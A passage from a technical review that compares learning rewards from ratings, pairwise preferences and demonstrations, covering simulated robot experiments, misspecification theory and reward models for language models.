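When Wulfe and colleagues tested DARD, their distance measure that takes the dynamics into account, they compared regression with preference learning in two further tasks, Bouncing Balls and Reacher. In Reacher, a simulated arm has to bring its tip to a target. The training data contained 2 million transitions for Bouncing Balls and 4 million for Reacher.

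They repeated the process five times, from data collection to training new agents, so their standard errors include the variation between reward models. The distances below are for random behaviour.

| Task and reward | DARD distance | EPIC distance | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing Balls, true reward | 0 | 0 | 9.6 ± 0.4 |
| Bouncing Balls, shaped true reward | 0 | 0 | 12.0 ± 0.2 |
| Bouncing Balls, regression | 0.028 | 0.690 | 12.0 ± 0.1 |
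| Bouncing Balls, preferences | 0.110 | 0.697 | 10.8 ± 0.1 |
| Reacher, true reward | 0 | 0 | 82.4 ± 1.1 |
| Reacher, shaped true reward | 0 | 0 | 78.4 ± 3.2 |
| Reacher, regression | 0.050 | 0.182 | 82.3 ± 1.3 |
| Reacher, preferences | 0.064 | 0.165 | 32.8 ± 5.0 |

Regression did better in both tasks, but the comparison in Bouncing Balls was not quite fair because the regression labels came from the shaped reward, which is easier for an agent to learn from, while the simulated teacher compared segments by their true return. Agents trained on the regression model did exactly as well as agents trained on the shaped reward itself. Agents trained on the preference model did better than those trained on the unshaped true reward, so the preference model may have scored lower than regression only because its shaping was less helpful.

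This doesn't explain the result in Reacher, where the shaping brought no benefit and agents trained on the preference model earned less than half the return of the others. Wulfe and colleagues don't say what went wrong, but the cause may be the bonus they added to the standard task for reaching the target. Error-free comparisons show that a segment with the bonus is better than one without it, but they provide less information about how much better. If the model undervalued the bonus, an agent might have had too little incentive to reach the target.

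Whatever the cause, the distances were little indication of this result. In Reacher, the DARD distances correspond to correlations of 0.995 for regression and 0.992 for preferences, and by EPIC distance the preference model was even closer to the true reward than the regression model. In PointMaze, a preference model with a correlation of 0.994 produced near-optimal behaviour. The measures and tasks differ, but a designer can't assume that a distance small enough in one task will be small enough in another.

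### Six kinds of feedback in ten environments

Metz and colleagues extended the comparison to ten environments: six with simulated robots that walk, run, hop or swim, one with a robot arm and three with driving tasks. They simulated all the feedback, generating 10,000 items of each type, and repeated the data collection five times.

The experiments used segments of up to 50 steps from agents at 20 stages of training. For ratings, the range of segment returns was divided into ten equally wide bands, and each segment received a score from 1 to 10. For comparisons, the segment with the higher return was preferred, and pairs whose returns differed by less than 10% of the standard deviation were dropped, which removes the pairs people would find hardest to judge.

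They also simulated corrections and two less familiar types of feedback, descriptions and descriptive preferences. To produce a description, a program groups similar state-action pairs into a cluster and labels the cluster with its average reward. A descriptive preference indicates which of two clusters is better.

With error-free feedback, descriptions and descriptive preferences generally led to the best agents. Comparisons had no consistent advantage over the other types, and Metz and colleagues conclude that they are often assumed to be superior without good reason. Agents trained on some types of feedback matched the experts in three environments. In others, such as Swimmer and Ant, agents did much worse than those trained with the true reward.

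The success of descriptions is encouraging for regression, because a description is close to an exact label for a single step, so the model doesn't have to divide a segment's score among 50 steps. But the 10,000 clusters summarise the rewards of up to 500,000 steps, so a description contains more information about individual rewards than a rating does. Descriptions are also harder to obtain from people, who would have to judge an abstract group of similar moments, a difficulty that Metz and colleagues acknowledge.

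Their ratings avoid some problems of earlier regression experiments. The scale stops at 10, so no segment can dominate the fit as an unbounded total can. Ratings and comparisons both come from the same simulated returns, so human inconsistency affects neither. The experiment therefore compares the two types of feedback as if people were equally reliable at both, and neither type was generally better.

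### Demonstrations without AIRL

The same experiment includes demonstrations but does not test AIRL. Metz and colleagues paired each demonstration with a segment of random behaviour, treated the demonstration as preferred and trained a Bradley–Terry model on the pairs. They found that this worked better than pairing demonstrations with the behaviour of partly trained agents.

In AIRL, the policy that is compared with the expert improves throughout training, so the discriminator has to find ever finer differences between the two. Random behaviour never improves, so a model trained to tell it from expert behaviour can rely on obvious differences. In a walking task, the model can simply check whether the robot stays upright, and it may learn little about what distinguishes good walking from excellent walking.

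Demonstrations still did better than expected in some tasks. They were the best type of feedback in Swimmer, and they led to nearly expert performance in Humanoid, which simulates a two-legged robot. The demonstrators were not optimal. In Walker, for example, the five expert policies had returns between 3,098 and 5,860, and the researchers kept the best four. Ratings and comparisons came directly from the true reward, so they were not affected by the experts' weaknesses.

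### What noise did to the results

To simulate human error, Metz and colleagues added random noise of increasing strength. The noise moved ratings up or down the scale. For comparisons, they added noise to the returns and reversed the preference if this changed which segment scored higher, so mistakes were most common when two segments had nearly equal returns. For demonstrations, they changed the recorded states and actions without rerunning the simulation, so the noisy data were distorted recordings of an expert rather than recordings of an expert making mistakes.

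The correlation between the learned and true rewards generally fell as the noise increased. It fell most for ratings and comparisons and less for descriptions. The correlation for demonstrations started lower but fell less. The agents' performance was often more robust to noise than these correlations would suggest. It was more robust in Hopper and HalfCheetah than in Swimmer.

Moderate noise sometimes improved the agents, especially when they learned from corrections. Metz and colleagues suspect that it keeps the model from giving too much weight to tiny differences between similar segments. The simulated mistakes were most common on close pairs, like those of a Bradley–Terry teacher, so they may also have helped by adding information about the size of the differences. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

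These results depend on how the experiments simulate noise. The same random process perturbs every type of feedback, and the simulation doesn't include people who misunderstand the task or become stricter over time. Metz and colleagues warn that their method may underestimate mistakes such as misclicks, which can reverse even an obvious preference.

### Correlation with the true reward

Metz and colleagues also found little relationship between a reward model's correlation with the true reward and the performance of agents trained on that model. In the Ant task, the predicted rewards followed the true ones closely, but the agents did poorly. In Humanoid, the correlation was lower than in the other robot tasks, but the agents did well.

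This may not contradict the PointMaze results, where small distances went with high returns, because the newer experiment correlates the rewards directly, without first removing potential shaping. Wulfe and colleagues found that in Bouncing Balls, the direct correlation between the true reward and its shaped version was only about 0.18, although the two have the same optimal policies. A low correlation in Humanoid could therefore mean that the model had learned a shaped version of the true reward, or a different reward that worked.

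A reward model can also have a high correlation on recorded behaviour but make large errors elsewhere. Metz and colleagues fixed each reward model before training the agents and collected no further feedback on the agents' behaviour. They note that behaviour much better than the experts' would lie outside the training data. The Ant result may be due to errors outside that data or to difficulties in optimising the learned reward.

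### How the number of labels changes the ranking

In a final test, Metz and colleagues trained reward models on smaller parts of their data. Performance fell for all types of feedback, noticeably so for ratings and descriptions, but comparisons remained relatively effective. This result is preliminary because the rating bands and clusters still came from the full data set. Someone who had collected only a few labels would have had to define them with less information.

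The result fits the other experiments. Comparisons beat exact scores in the robot tasks with 700 labels, and no type of feedback won consistently with 10,000. With millions of labelled steps, regression models were usually closer to the true reward than preference models, although not by EPIC distance in Reacher. The tasks and algorithms also differed between these studies, so the number of labels may not be the only cause. To isolate its effect, researchers would have to train both methods on the same tasks with budgets ranging from hundreds of labels to millions, and measure how much human time each label takes.

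## When human teachers do not behave as the methods assume

Simulated teachers mostly make random mistakes, but people also make systematic ones, which more data does not average out. Each method infers a reward from a teacher's behaviour by assuming how the reward produced that behaviour. Regression assumes that labels equal the reward on average, preference comparison assumes that choices follow a logistic rule, and AIRL assumes that the expert usually takes the best action. If the assumption is false, a method can fit the data perfectly and still learn the wrong reward.

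### Three wrong inferences

Suppose a rater watches a robot arm through a single camera and labels a clip 1 whenever the gripper seems to hold a cup. In 80% of clips where the gripper only hovers in front of the cup, it looks like a successful grasp. Regression then learns a reward of 0.8 for hovering, though the true reward is 0. If real attempts to grasp the cup succeed only 60% of the time, the agent gets more reward on average by hovering.

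Suppose a rater compares two clips of a robot, where clearing a cup off a table is worth 3 and wiping the table is worth 2. In one clip the robot clears a cup and then waits, and in the other it waits and then wipes. If the rater remembers the end of a clip best and gives the first half only half its weight, they value the clips at 1.5 and 2 and pick the second 62% of the time. Fitting the summed-reward model to these choices makes wiping worth 0.5 more than clearing, when it is worth 1 less. Clips in the opposite order would correct this, but they may be rare, because a competent robot clears the table before wiping it.

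An expert's habits can mislead IRL in the same way. Suppose a driver can reach the depot in five minutes by the main road or in three by a safe shortcut, and each minute has a reward of −1. Out of habit, she takes the main road on 90% of days. Under the maximum-entropy model, this means the main road's return is log(0.9/0.1) = 2.2 higher than the shortcut's. The main road's return is −5, so the learner infers −7.2 for the shortcut, adding a penalty of 4.2 to the −3 for travel time. If roadworks later lengthen the main road to seven minutes, an agent maximizing this learned reward still takes it and arrives four minutes later than it would by the shortcut.

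A driver who really dislikes the shortcut, perhaps because it passes a school, would produce the same data. Learning her habits together with her reward doesn't solve the problem. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that a learner searching for the simplest joint explanation of a single data set always has degenerate solutions available. One such solution is that the driver wants to do exactly what she does.

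### Which errors are harmless

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which mistakes about the demonstrator do no harm. Let f(R) be the policy that the learner expects from someone with reward R, and g(R) the policy that such a person really follows. With unlimited data, the learner finds a reward R_h for which

f(R_h) = g(R*),

where R* is the true reward. The mistake is harmless if R_h is always equivalent to R*. By the weaker of two standards, equivalent rewards have the same optimal policies in the environment where the demonstrations took place. By the stricter one, they rank all policies in the same order.

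The results cover three models of the demonstrator, including the maximum-entropy model that AIRL assumes. Another is the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, which chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ*(s, a)), so better actions are more likely.

| Assumed demonstrator | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
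| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the real demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | A wrong β |
| Maximum-entropy | No simple description | A wrong weight on entropy |

As with comparisons, a wrong β is harmless because it only changes the scale of the inferred rewards.

The habitual driver falls outside the harmless cases because she usually takes the worse route. If she took the shortcut on 60% of days, the Boltzmann model with β = 1 would still be wrong about her, since it predicts 88%. The learner would infer a penalty of 1.6 for the shortcut and a return of −4.6, which is still better than the main road's −5, so it would choose the right route. But the weaker standard does not protect against later changes in travel times. If the main road became a minute faster, the agent would switch to it and lose a minute.

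### Slightly wrong discounting or dynamics

Neither standard tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics. In 2022, Skalse and Abate expected that a slightly wrong value would at least lead to similar policies. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that this is not guaranteed. They compared rewards using a STARC distance, which is 0 for rewards that rank policies the same way, about 0.71 for unrelated rewards and 1 for opposite rewards. However small the error in the discount factor, no bound below 0.5 on the distance between the learned and true rewards holds for every reward, unless the agent's actions have no effect on what happens next. The same is true of any error in the dynamics.

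A small error in the assumed discount factor can cause a large error in the learned reward. Suppose the expert discounts with γ = 0.90 and the learner assumes 0.91. The learner can add 0.91Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to its reward, for any potential Φ, without changing how well it fits the demonstrations. For an agent that trains with γ = 0.90, this addition is harmless shaping plus an extra 0.01Φ(s′). If Φ is 1,000 in some state, the agent receives a bonus of 10 every time it enters that state.

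The sticky passage in the two-cell task shows the same effect for dynamics. Suppose the learner assumes the passage sticks on 10% of attempts, when it sticks on 11%. A reward of 100 for getting through and −900 for getting stuck averages to zero at 10%, so the learner can add it to the learned reward without affecting the fit. At 11%, the average is −10 per attempt.

Both examples rely on hidden terms that are far larger than the rest of the reward. The theorems describe the worst case, and a learner that favours small or simple rewards would be less likely to add such terms. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the set of candidate rewards, as long as the true reward remains in it. AIRL's state-only reward is one such restriction, and it rules out the passage example.

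There may be no correct discount factor for human demonstrators. Skalse and Abate cite behavioural research suggesting that people discount hyperbolically, meaning that they are most impatient over short delays. People are also often sensitive to risk, whereas most IRL methods assume that they care only about the average return.

Small errors in the observed policy can also reverse the inferred preference. An expert who finishes from cell s1 in 50.1% of attempts seems to slightly prefer finishing, but sampling error could easily lower the observed rate to 49.9%, which would reverse the inferred ranking of the two actions. Skalse and Abate prove that no model in which the policy changes smoothly with the reward, including the Boltzmann and maximum-entropy models, can exclude such reversals. The practical harm is limited, because an expert who is nearly indifferent between two actions loses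 little if the agent picks the wrong one.

### When a better model gives a better reward

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They measured error in the human model by its KL divergence, which is zero if the model predicts a person's action probabilities exactly, and error in the reward by the squared distance between its inferred and true parameters.

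Their first theorem shows that when actions are continuous, any data set could have come from a demonstrator who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose reward is very different from the inferred one, with a squared error more than half of the largest possible value. They construct this demonstrator by making her overvalue tiny intervals around exactly the actions in the data, a bias that real people are unlikely to have.

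The second theorem is positive. It assumes that the logarithm of each action's probability is a strongly concave function of the reward parameters θ, for both the person and the model. Then

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence,

where c measures the strength of the concavity. If c is 1 and the divergence is 0.05, the expected squared error is at most 0.1. Roughly speaking, the assumption means that an action that becomes less likely as a reward increases can't become more likely again as the reward increases further. Hong and colleagues show that this can fail even in a 3 × 3 grid, where going up is best if the reward parameter is below 4 or above 6 but not in between.

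They also bound the divergence that results from mistaken beliefs about the dynamics:

KL divergence ≤ 2|A| R_max Δ / (1 − γ)²,

where |A| is the number of actions, R_max the largest reward and Δ the largest error in the transition probabilities. The bound shrinks in proportion to the error, but it can be very loose. In the grid tasks that Hong and colleagues tested, with five actions, a reward of 3 for the goal and γ = 0.98, it is 75,000 times Δ. An error of only 0.01 would allow a divergence of 750.

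Their experiments are therefore more informative than the bound. In three grids, simulated demonstrators either underestimated how often they would slip or gave too little weight to the future. In the game Lunar Lander, they misjudged the effect of engine power or had not finished learning to play. In each case, the reward error grew gradually with the error in the model of the human.

Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so a learner that assumed near-optimal play wrongly inferred where they were trying to land. The estimate of the landing site improved steadily as the researchers mixed more of the imitated human policy into the assumed model. These results from people are encouraging, but the researchers improved the assumed model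 by mixing in the correct one, which a designer would not have.

In simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021) compared learners given a correct model of a person's irrationality with learners that assumed Boltzmann rationality. Wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality harmed reward inference far more than differences between kinds of irrationality did, and some kinds even made the reward easier to infer. One simulated person planned at most four steps ahead, so she went to a nearby reward instead of a larger one further away. The Boltzmann learner inferred that the distant reward was not much more attractive than the nearby one.

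Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues' distance between parameters can be tiny for rewards with opposite rankings. They also point out that the positive theorem assumes the data determine a unique reward, which is rarely true. The experiments avoid this difficulty because each has only one unknown number, either the value of the goal or the position of the landing pad. A neural network can represent large shaping terms in the reward, which a single unknown number can't, so the favourable results may not extend to AIRL.

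### Correct comparisons and the wrong reward

A learned reward can also fail even when the teacher makes no mistakes. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested this in simulation in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They generated 324 trajectories by adding different amounts of randomness to an expert policy, and a program labelled all 52,326 pairs according to the true reward. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model to these labels and checked it on 1,770 pairs from 60 other trajectories. They then trained agents for a million steps on the learned reward and on the true one, with three runs each.

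| Task | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, agents trained on the learned reward scored higher on that reward than the successful agents trained on the true reward did, so poor training does not explain these failures.

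The failures came from causal confusion, in which a model relies on features that accompany success but don't cause it. In the feeding task, nearly all trajectories approached the patient's mouth from the front, so the model learned to reward moving the spoon in that direction instead of bringing it closer to the mouth. Moving in that direction also brings the spoon closer until it reaches the mouth, but the agent then received more reward by moving it past the patient's head. In the reaching task, high speed was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data, and the agent learned to fold its arm and spin.

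Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, greatly improved the results for reaching, but it did not fix the main problem in the feeding task, because the spoon's position is relevant. Leaving out relevant inputs was worse. When the reward model's inputs did not include what happened to the food, success at feeding fell from 97% to 4%, although an agent with the same limited inputs succeeded 99% of the time when it trained on the true reward.

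Errors in the labels made the confusion worse. When a simulated Bradley–Terry teacher mislabelled about 3% of the pairs, the agents did much worse, although accuracy on held-out pairs stayed high. For the feeding task, Tien and colleagues measured the EPIC distance between the learned rewards and the true reward. On the original trajectories, the model trained on the noisy labels was closer to the true reward than the model trained on perfect labels (0.136 against 0.165), but on the behaviour of agents in training it was further away (0.164 against 0.130). In theory, this kind of noise provides information about the size of reward differences, but here its harm outweighed any benefit.

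Tien and colleagues tried the usual remedy, repeated labelling, in a preliminary test. They added comparisons of ten new trajectories in each of 50 rounds, but the agents still performed poorly. Simpler rewards were easier to learn. For a running robot whose reward depended mainly on forward speed, 7,140 comparisons were enough for the learned reward to roughly match the true one.

All the labels in these experiments were synthetic, and the researchers tested neither regression nor AIRL, but both would face the same gap in the data. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes a video game in which agents should collect a coin that is always on the right, but learn to run right instead. An expert's demonstrations in that game would fit either goal, and so would correct scores for those demonstrations.

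### What the feedback costs people

In White and colleagues' sessions, people took about 4 seconds to rate one clip and about 7 to compare two. Comparisons took more than twice as long as ratings for one simulated robot, mainly because the clips in each pair looked very similar.

These times depend heavily on what people have to watch. Kharyal and colleagues used clips of 200 steps because 50 steps were too short to judge the behaviour properly. Their participants gave 159 ratings for one task and 115 for another in about an hour, including the instructions, or at most about 13 seconds per rating. Comparisons took far longer in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), a study of how to adapt assistive robots to their users. In the 30 minutes allowed, participants completed about 41 of the 153 comparisons needed to cover every pair of the robot's 18 configurations, or one every 44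 seconds, and became severely fatigued. The study also let people describe what they wanted in their own words, and their answers averaged 73 words.

More informative scores can require more effort. *Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars* (2016), a study of crowd ratings, found that people took much longer per question to express magnitudes on an adjustable scale than to give star ratings or compare pairs. Many had trouble setting the scale and remembering all their earlier ratings. Participants preferred the rankings that came from their pairwise comparisons.

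Demonstrations take at least as long as the task itself and require the skill to perform it, which the Lunar Lander players often lacked. They can also be physically tiring. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), twelve people who answered preference queries rated the physical demand 3.8 on average on a standard workload questionnaire. In an earlier study by Merker and colleagues, twelve other people who corrected a robot by moving its arm by hand gave an average rating of 31.7. The difference is large, but the ratings come from separate studies.

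The interface also affects how well agents perform after the same amount of feedback time. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), expert users gave feedback for 21 minutes with each of two tools. Agents earned an average reward of 1,043 when users could explore and compare groups of behaviours, and 648 when users compared pairs. The group interface led to the better policy in seven of ten sessions.

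Speed and effort do not show whether different people would give the same answers. The earlier findings that people compare more consistently than they score do not measure agreement between people for all three kinds of feedback. Accuracy is also hard to measure, because researchers can't see what a person really wants. *CRED* (2026) gave 25 participants instructions that defined the true reward, so the researchers could check the rewards inferred from six answers per task, but only for goals they had assigned.

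None of these studies had the same people rate, compare and demonstrate the same task. Gleave and colleagues, Wulfe and colleagues, and Metz and colleagues compared rewards learned from different types of feedback, but only with simulated teachers. Fu and colleagues tested AIRL on demonstrations from trained policies, not people. This may make AIRL look better than it would with human teachers, since Skalse and Abate cite work by Orsini and colleagues on adversarial imitation that found detectable differences between human demonstrations and data generated under the standard assumptions.

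## The same choice in training language models

A language model writes text by repeatedly choosing the next token, a word or part of a word. After training it to imitate large amounts of existing text, developers often use a learned reward to make its answers more helpful or less harmful. They can learn this reward from ratings of single responses, comparisons of two responses to the same prompt, or expert-written responses, called demonstrations.

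### One prompt, one response

*Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) treats a prompt and its response as a one-step episode, with the prompt as the state and the whole response as the action. Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward. The potential at the end of an episode is zero, so this term equals −Φ(x) for every response to prompt x. Shaping can therefore only add the same constant to all the rewards for a prompt.

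This constant doesn't affect which response is best. Bradley–Terry choices depend only on differences in reward, so comparing responses to the same prompt can't determine the constant, but ratings can. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, note that a predicted rating of 3 out of 4 means "mostly helpful" for any prompt, so developers can discard every training example below some threshold. A Bradley–Terry score is meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt. The scores from their best model ranged from −33.5 to 2.7.

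*InverseRLignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) describes the same process token by token. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the text with that token added. These transitions are deterministic, so the reward can't shift between possible outcomes of an action. The dynamics also never change while the model is only writing a response. AIRL was meant for agents that face changes such as a moved wall or a disabled leg, and neither has a counterpart here. However, the range of prompts does change, and so does the kind of responses the model writes as training proceeds.

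AIRL's guarantee would not apply at the token level, because it requires all states to be linked through shared predecessors. A text has only one predecessor, the same text without its last token, so two texts are linked only if they are identical up to their last token.

### Scoring without a true reward

Researchers can write down the true reward for a maze and hide it from the learner, but they cannot write down a true reward for the quality of an answer. So they usually test a reward model on judgements held out from training, or use it to train a language model and judge that model's answers.

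A common test of the first kind is RewardBench, which has 2,985 tasks. Each has a prompt, a better response and a worse one. A reward model passes a task if it scores the better response higher, so random guessing gives 50%. The overall score averages four categories: ordinary chat, hard chat (telling a great answer from a good one), safety and reasoning. The test only checks order, so a model gets the same credit whether it scores the better response higher by 0.01 or by 10.

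The result also depends on who judged the responses. Wang and colleagues compared their best reward model with a leading rival on the hard chat tasks. The two scored within 2.2 points of each other where people had supplied the labels, but Wang's model was 11 to 19 points behind where the labels came from the language model GPT-4. The team suspects that the rival had learned from GPT-4's judgements. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, checked 50 tasks that their ten best reward models often got wrong. A majority of their three annotators agreed with the benchmark's answer on 98% of these tasks. The annotators were doctoral students who specialise in language models, and other users may prefer different responses.

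Judging a reward model by training a language model on it has the same weakness as the rollout method, because the result also depends on the reinforcement learning algorithm. Wang and colleagues used one reward model with two algorithms and tested the trained models on Arena Hard, a set of prompts on which GPT-4-Turbo judges the answers. The language model scored 55.7 before this training, 58.6 after training with PPO and 85.0 after training with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm. Someone who had tried only PPO could have concluded that the reward model was nearly useless.

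### Ratings and comparisons of the same responses

Comparing regression with preference learning is difficult if the ratings and the comparisons come from different texts. Wang and colleagues collected both for the same prompts and responses. Annotators rated each of two responses to a prompt on a five-point scale for helpfulness and four other qualities. They then chose the better response and marked it as slightly better, better or much better. They could reject both responses as invalid but could not declare a tie.

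Three to five annotators judged most pairs. The researchers coded the answers from −3 to 3, averaged the three most similar ones and rounded the result. They dropped 10% of the pairs because even these three answers were more than two steps apart. They also dropped the 22% whose average rounded to zero, as happens when two annotators slightly prefer one response and the third slightly prefers the other. This left 7,118 pairs.

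The Bradley–Terry model estimates the size of a reward gap from how often people choose the worse option, and the filtering removed much of that information. Without the pairs on which people disagreed, the data look as if they came from a teacher who rarely makes mistakes. Most of the remaining information about magnitude is in the labels "slightly better", "better" and "much better". The filtering also raised the annotators' measured agreement from 0.49 to 0.88, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The higher figure overstates their consistency, because discarding conflicting answers would raise agreement in any data set.

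Preferences correlated at 0.90 with differences in helpfulness ratings. When two responses had the same rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, so comparisons capture differences that a five-point scale is too coarse to show. This is a reason not to convert ratings into comparisons to save effort. When Wang and colleagues tried it in early experiments, the resulting Bradley–Terry models were comparatively poor.

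They trained the regression models with squared error and tested three losses for the comparisons. If Δ is the predicted reward of the preferred response minus that of the other, m is the strength of the preference from 1 to 3, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), the losses are

plain: −log σ(Δ)

margin: −log σ(Δ − m)

scaled: −m log σ(Δ).

Suppose annotators rate one response much better than another, so that m = 3, and the model predicts a reward gap of 1. Gradient descent then pushes the two rewards apart with a weight of 0.27 under the plain loss, 0.88 under the margin loss and 0.81 under the scaled loss. Once the gap has grown to 5, the weights are 0.007, 0.12 and 0.02. The margin loss keeps widening the gap until it is well above 3. The scaled loss has the same effect as showing the model the pair three times.

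All the reward models started from the same language model with 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in its network.

| Training | Overall | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, helpfulness only | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Regression, five qualities | 92.4 | 95.0 | 85.5 | 94.0 | 95.1 |
| Bradley–Terry, plain | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
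| Bradley–Terry, margin | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Bradley–Terry, scaled | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |

The best regression model and the best Bradley–Terry model score 0.3 points apart on RewardBench. With 2,985 tasks, the standard error of a score near 93% is about half a point even if every task counts equally, so the gap is too small to show which model is better. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the data matters little as long as training uses everything the annotators expressed. The plain Bradley–Terry loss, which ignores the strength of preferences, did worse on hard chat and safety but best on reasoning. Since RewardBench only checks whether responses are ranked in the right order, it doesn't measure any benefit from the information about magnitude in ratings.

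### Forty smaller models

Ahrabian and colleagues repeated the comparison with 40 language models of 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters, using the same two sets of annotations. Regression scored higher with 37 of the models, and its average lead across all 40 was 13 points.

| Starting model | Regression | Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 59.0 | 61.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 83.2 | 68.7 |
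| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 86.5 | 76.1 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 88.1 | 72.3 |
| Falcon3, 10 billion | 85.9 | 57.7 |

They report that the gap is much smaller for stronger models, such as the 7-billion-parameter Qwen and 9-billion-parameter Gemma models in the table. They suggest that it could vanish at 70 billion parameters, in line with Wang and colleagues' result. Their scores don't support this trend. The Gemma model's gap is above the average, and the gap averages 5 points across the nine models with fewer than 2 billion parameters and 17 points across the nineteen with more than 7 billion.

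The poor Bradley–Terry scores probably have more to do with training than with the comparisons. Several are in the mid-fifties, close to guessing, although a 70-billion-parameter model trained on almost the same data with the same plain loss scored 91.5. Ahrabian and colleagues observed more overfitting and instability with this method. Their Bradley–Terry models went through the comparisons only once, in batches of 64, for about 106 updates. The regression models went through the ratings twice, and because every pair contains two rated responses, they received at least 420 updates.

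The data weren't fully matched either, because the ratings still included the pairs that the comparison data left out. The zeros for these pairs came from averaging conflicting answers. Annotators had no option to mark a pair as indistinguishable, although Ahrabian and colleagues say that they did. The regression models also benefited from comparisons, because the researchers combined the five predicted qualities using the weights that best reproduced held-out preferences. The study gives someone with a small model and a few thousand labels a good reason to try ratings first, but it doesn't show that ratings contain more information about what people want.

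### Whether the right order is enough

In sports, the Bradley–Terry model works because each competitor plays many matches. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) note in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by users' votes, had collected 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, over 26,000 per model. They contrast this with reward learning, where each response typically appears in only one comparison, too few to estimate a separate score for it. As with clips of robots, the method can still work because a single network predicts all the scores. Under smoothness assumptions, Sun and colleagues prove that the predicted differences in reward approach the true ones as comparisons accumulate.

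They also argue that the Bradley–Terry model isn't necessary. If a developer has the language model write many responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, only the order matters. Any learned reward r̂ will do if

(r̂_1 − r̂_2)(r_1 − r_2) > 0

for any two responses with different true rewards r_1 and r_2. Sun and colleagues call this order consistency. It allows r̂ to be any increasing function of the true reward, a much looser requirement than recovering the reward up to shaping and rescaling.

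Learning the order doesn't require modelling exactly how often annotators make mistakes. If they are right more often than not about every pair, the ordering that agrees with them most often is the true one. Sun and colleagues also prove a weak bound for models that agree with annotators almost perfectly. For a model that matches 99.75% of annotations, it guarantees the right order for at most 80% of pairs. Annotators in their simulations made mistakes on 5% to 38% of pairs, so no model could predict 99.75% of their answers.

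The proposed alternative is an ordinary classifier that takes one response at a time and learns to predict whether that response won its comparison. The log-odds of winning serve as the reward. Suppose three responses have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and a Bradley–Terry teacher compares each with one of the other two at random. The responses win 19%, 50% and 81% of the time, so their win rates give the right order.

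Sun and colleagues tested both methods on fixed numerical summaries of responses from six language models. A published reward model served as the true, or "golden", reward and was used to simulate the annotators. They measured how much the golden reward improved when the learned reward was used to pick the best of 500 responses. The classifiers generally did better, and the Bradley–Terry model led only when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. This is surprising because the simulated annotators made mistakes exactly as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts. The golden reward is itself a learned model, so the experiments can't detect errors it shares with the rewards being tested. They also didn't include regression on ratings.

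Comparing responses to different prompts improved the results further, especially when the responses to each prompt were similar in quality. Responses to different prompts differ more in quality on average, so the simulated annotators make fewer mistakes. Such comparisons can also reveal the constant that comparisons within a prompt leave undetermined. The experiment used no human annotators, so it didn't test whether people could judge, for example, if a recipe is better than an answer about tax law.

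Picking the best of 500 responses is also the use for which order suffices. When developers train the language model itself, they usually penalise it for moving away from its starting point π_0. With a penalty of weight β, the best policy is

π(y | x) ∝ π_0(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β).

Suppose two responses were equally likely before training and β is 1. If their rewards differ by 1, training should raise the probability of the better one to 73%, and if they differ by 10, to 99.995%. Both reward functions rank the responses the same way, but only one can match how strongly the user prefers the better response.

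### Rewards from expert responses

Developers already collect expert responses for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a language model to predict each token of the expert's response from the text before it. Sun and van der Schaar point out that this is behavioural cloning. They tried to learn a reward from the same data by making the model's distribution of responses match the expert's. Measuring the mismatch by how poorly the model predicts the expert's responses gives supervised fine-tuning again. If they instead measure how unlikely the model's responses would be for the expert, they get a discriminator like the one in AIRL and use the discriminator's log-odds as the reward.

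AIRL alternates between training the discriminator and training the policy. Because adversarial training is unstable and takes a lot of compute for language models, their method trains the discriminator once and then uses it to pick the best of many responses. This discriminator judges each response as a whole, like the one in Fu and colleagues' unsuccessful whole-trajectory baseline.

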